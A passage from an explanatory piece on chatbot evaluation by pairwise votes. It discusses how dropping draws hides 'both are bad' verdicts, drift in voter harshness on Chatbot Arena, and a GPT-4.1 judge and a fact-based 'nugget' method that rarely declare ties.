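Lee also tried counting each tie as half a vote for each side. For one of the closer pairs, this cut the margin from 0.133 to 0.105, which by the rule would increase the number of votes needed by 60%. The rule overstates the increase because it assumes every vote is a full win or loss, and counting ties as half-votes lowers the variance.

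### What dropping draws hides

Lee drops draws because they don't show which chatbot is better. That makes sense when choosing between two chatbots, but it removes the only votes that could show whether either was good enough. The table gives invented results for two pairs of chatbots, with 1,000 votes per pair.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot better | 448 | 224 |
| Second chatbot better | 352 | 176 |
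| Tie | 150 | 50 |
| Both are bad | 50 | 550 |
| First chatbot's share of decisive votes | 56% | 56% |

Users rejected both answers in more than half of the second pair's comparisons and in one in twenty of the first pair's, although the two pairs look alike in the last row.

Something similar, though less extreme, happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed flat, so the rise came from votes that would otherwise have picked a winner. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the remaining decisive votes didn't change, so an analyst who dropped the draws would have missed the trend.

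Chen and colleagues argue that voters became harder to please as AI improved. An average chatbot on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, but voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6%, compared with 19.4%). Individual voters, identified in the log by a code based on their network address, rejected more answers over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. An analyst who kept these rejections might have concluded that the chatbots were getting worse.

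People may have started asking harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't detect, because the log doesn't include the text of the questions. Adjusting for language, topic and difficulty lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers also can't tell from the data whether voters raised their acceptability threshold or just read more closely and noticed more mistakes. In either case, researchers can't safely compare rejection rates from different years.

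Chen and colleagues corrected for most of the drift. For each unchanged chatbot, they measured the monthly rise in rejections on pairs without it and subtracted that rise from the chatbot's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site could do this routinely by keeping a few old chatbots in its comparisons.

Rejections also undercount bad answers, because a voter who finds only one answer acceptable will pick it. If people press "both are bad" whenever neither answer is acceptable, and only then, at least 17% of all the answers on Chatbot Arena were unacceptable. The figure could be as high as 49% if every losing answer was unacceptable too (17% plus half of the 64.3% of votes that picked a winner). Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters to pick the better answer and then judge whether each one is acceptable. This would give an exact count, but it would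 still group irrelevant answers with relevant but weak ones.

### A model judge that rarely declared a draw

AI judges can also declare fewer draws than people do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the 5,103 search comparisons in the table of draws above. When people had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one about 66% of the time. But it declared a tie in only 4.25% of comparisons, whereas people had called 31.9% either a tie or both bad.

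The judge's instructions probably contributed to its missing most draws. It could choose only A, B or a tie, so it had no way to reject both answers. The instructions described a tie as two answers with the same sources and nearly identical information, but two bad answers may not fit that description. The judge also had to begin by explaining "why each answer correctly answers the user question", which makes sense only if both do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 couldn't recognise a bad answer. Newer judges' use of ties also depends heavily on their instructions.

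The researchers' main method was to compare the facts in each answer. GPT-4.1 used web pages and the two answers to list about 12 facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain, then checked which ones each answer included. Scores within 0.07 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as a tie. This method matched people's choice of winner about 54% of the time, less often than the GPT-4.1 judge did. It also picked the opposite winner less often, 817 times compared with 1,102, partly because it produced more ties.

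Some of the disagreements came from vague questions. One user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered their history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and how to cook them. The user preferred the second answer, but the method ranked the first higher. Both answers were relevant to the question, and only the user knew what information they wanted.

The method also treats two answers that each contain 90% of the facts the same as two that each contain 10%, because it uses only the difference between their scores. Reporting the scores themselves could help distinguish ties between good answers from ties between bad ones. Researchers would first need to check the scores against people's "both are bad" votes, which Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues left out of their main comparison of scores and preferences.
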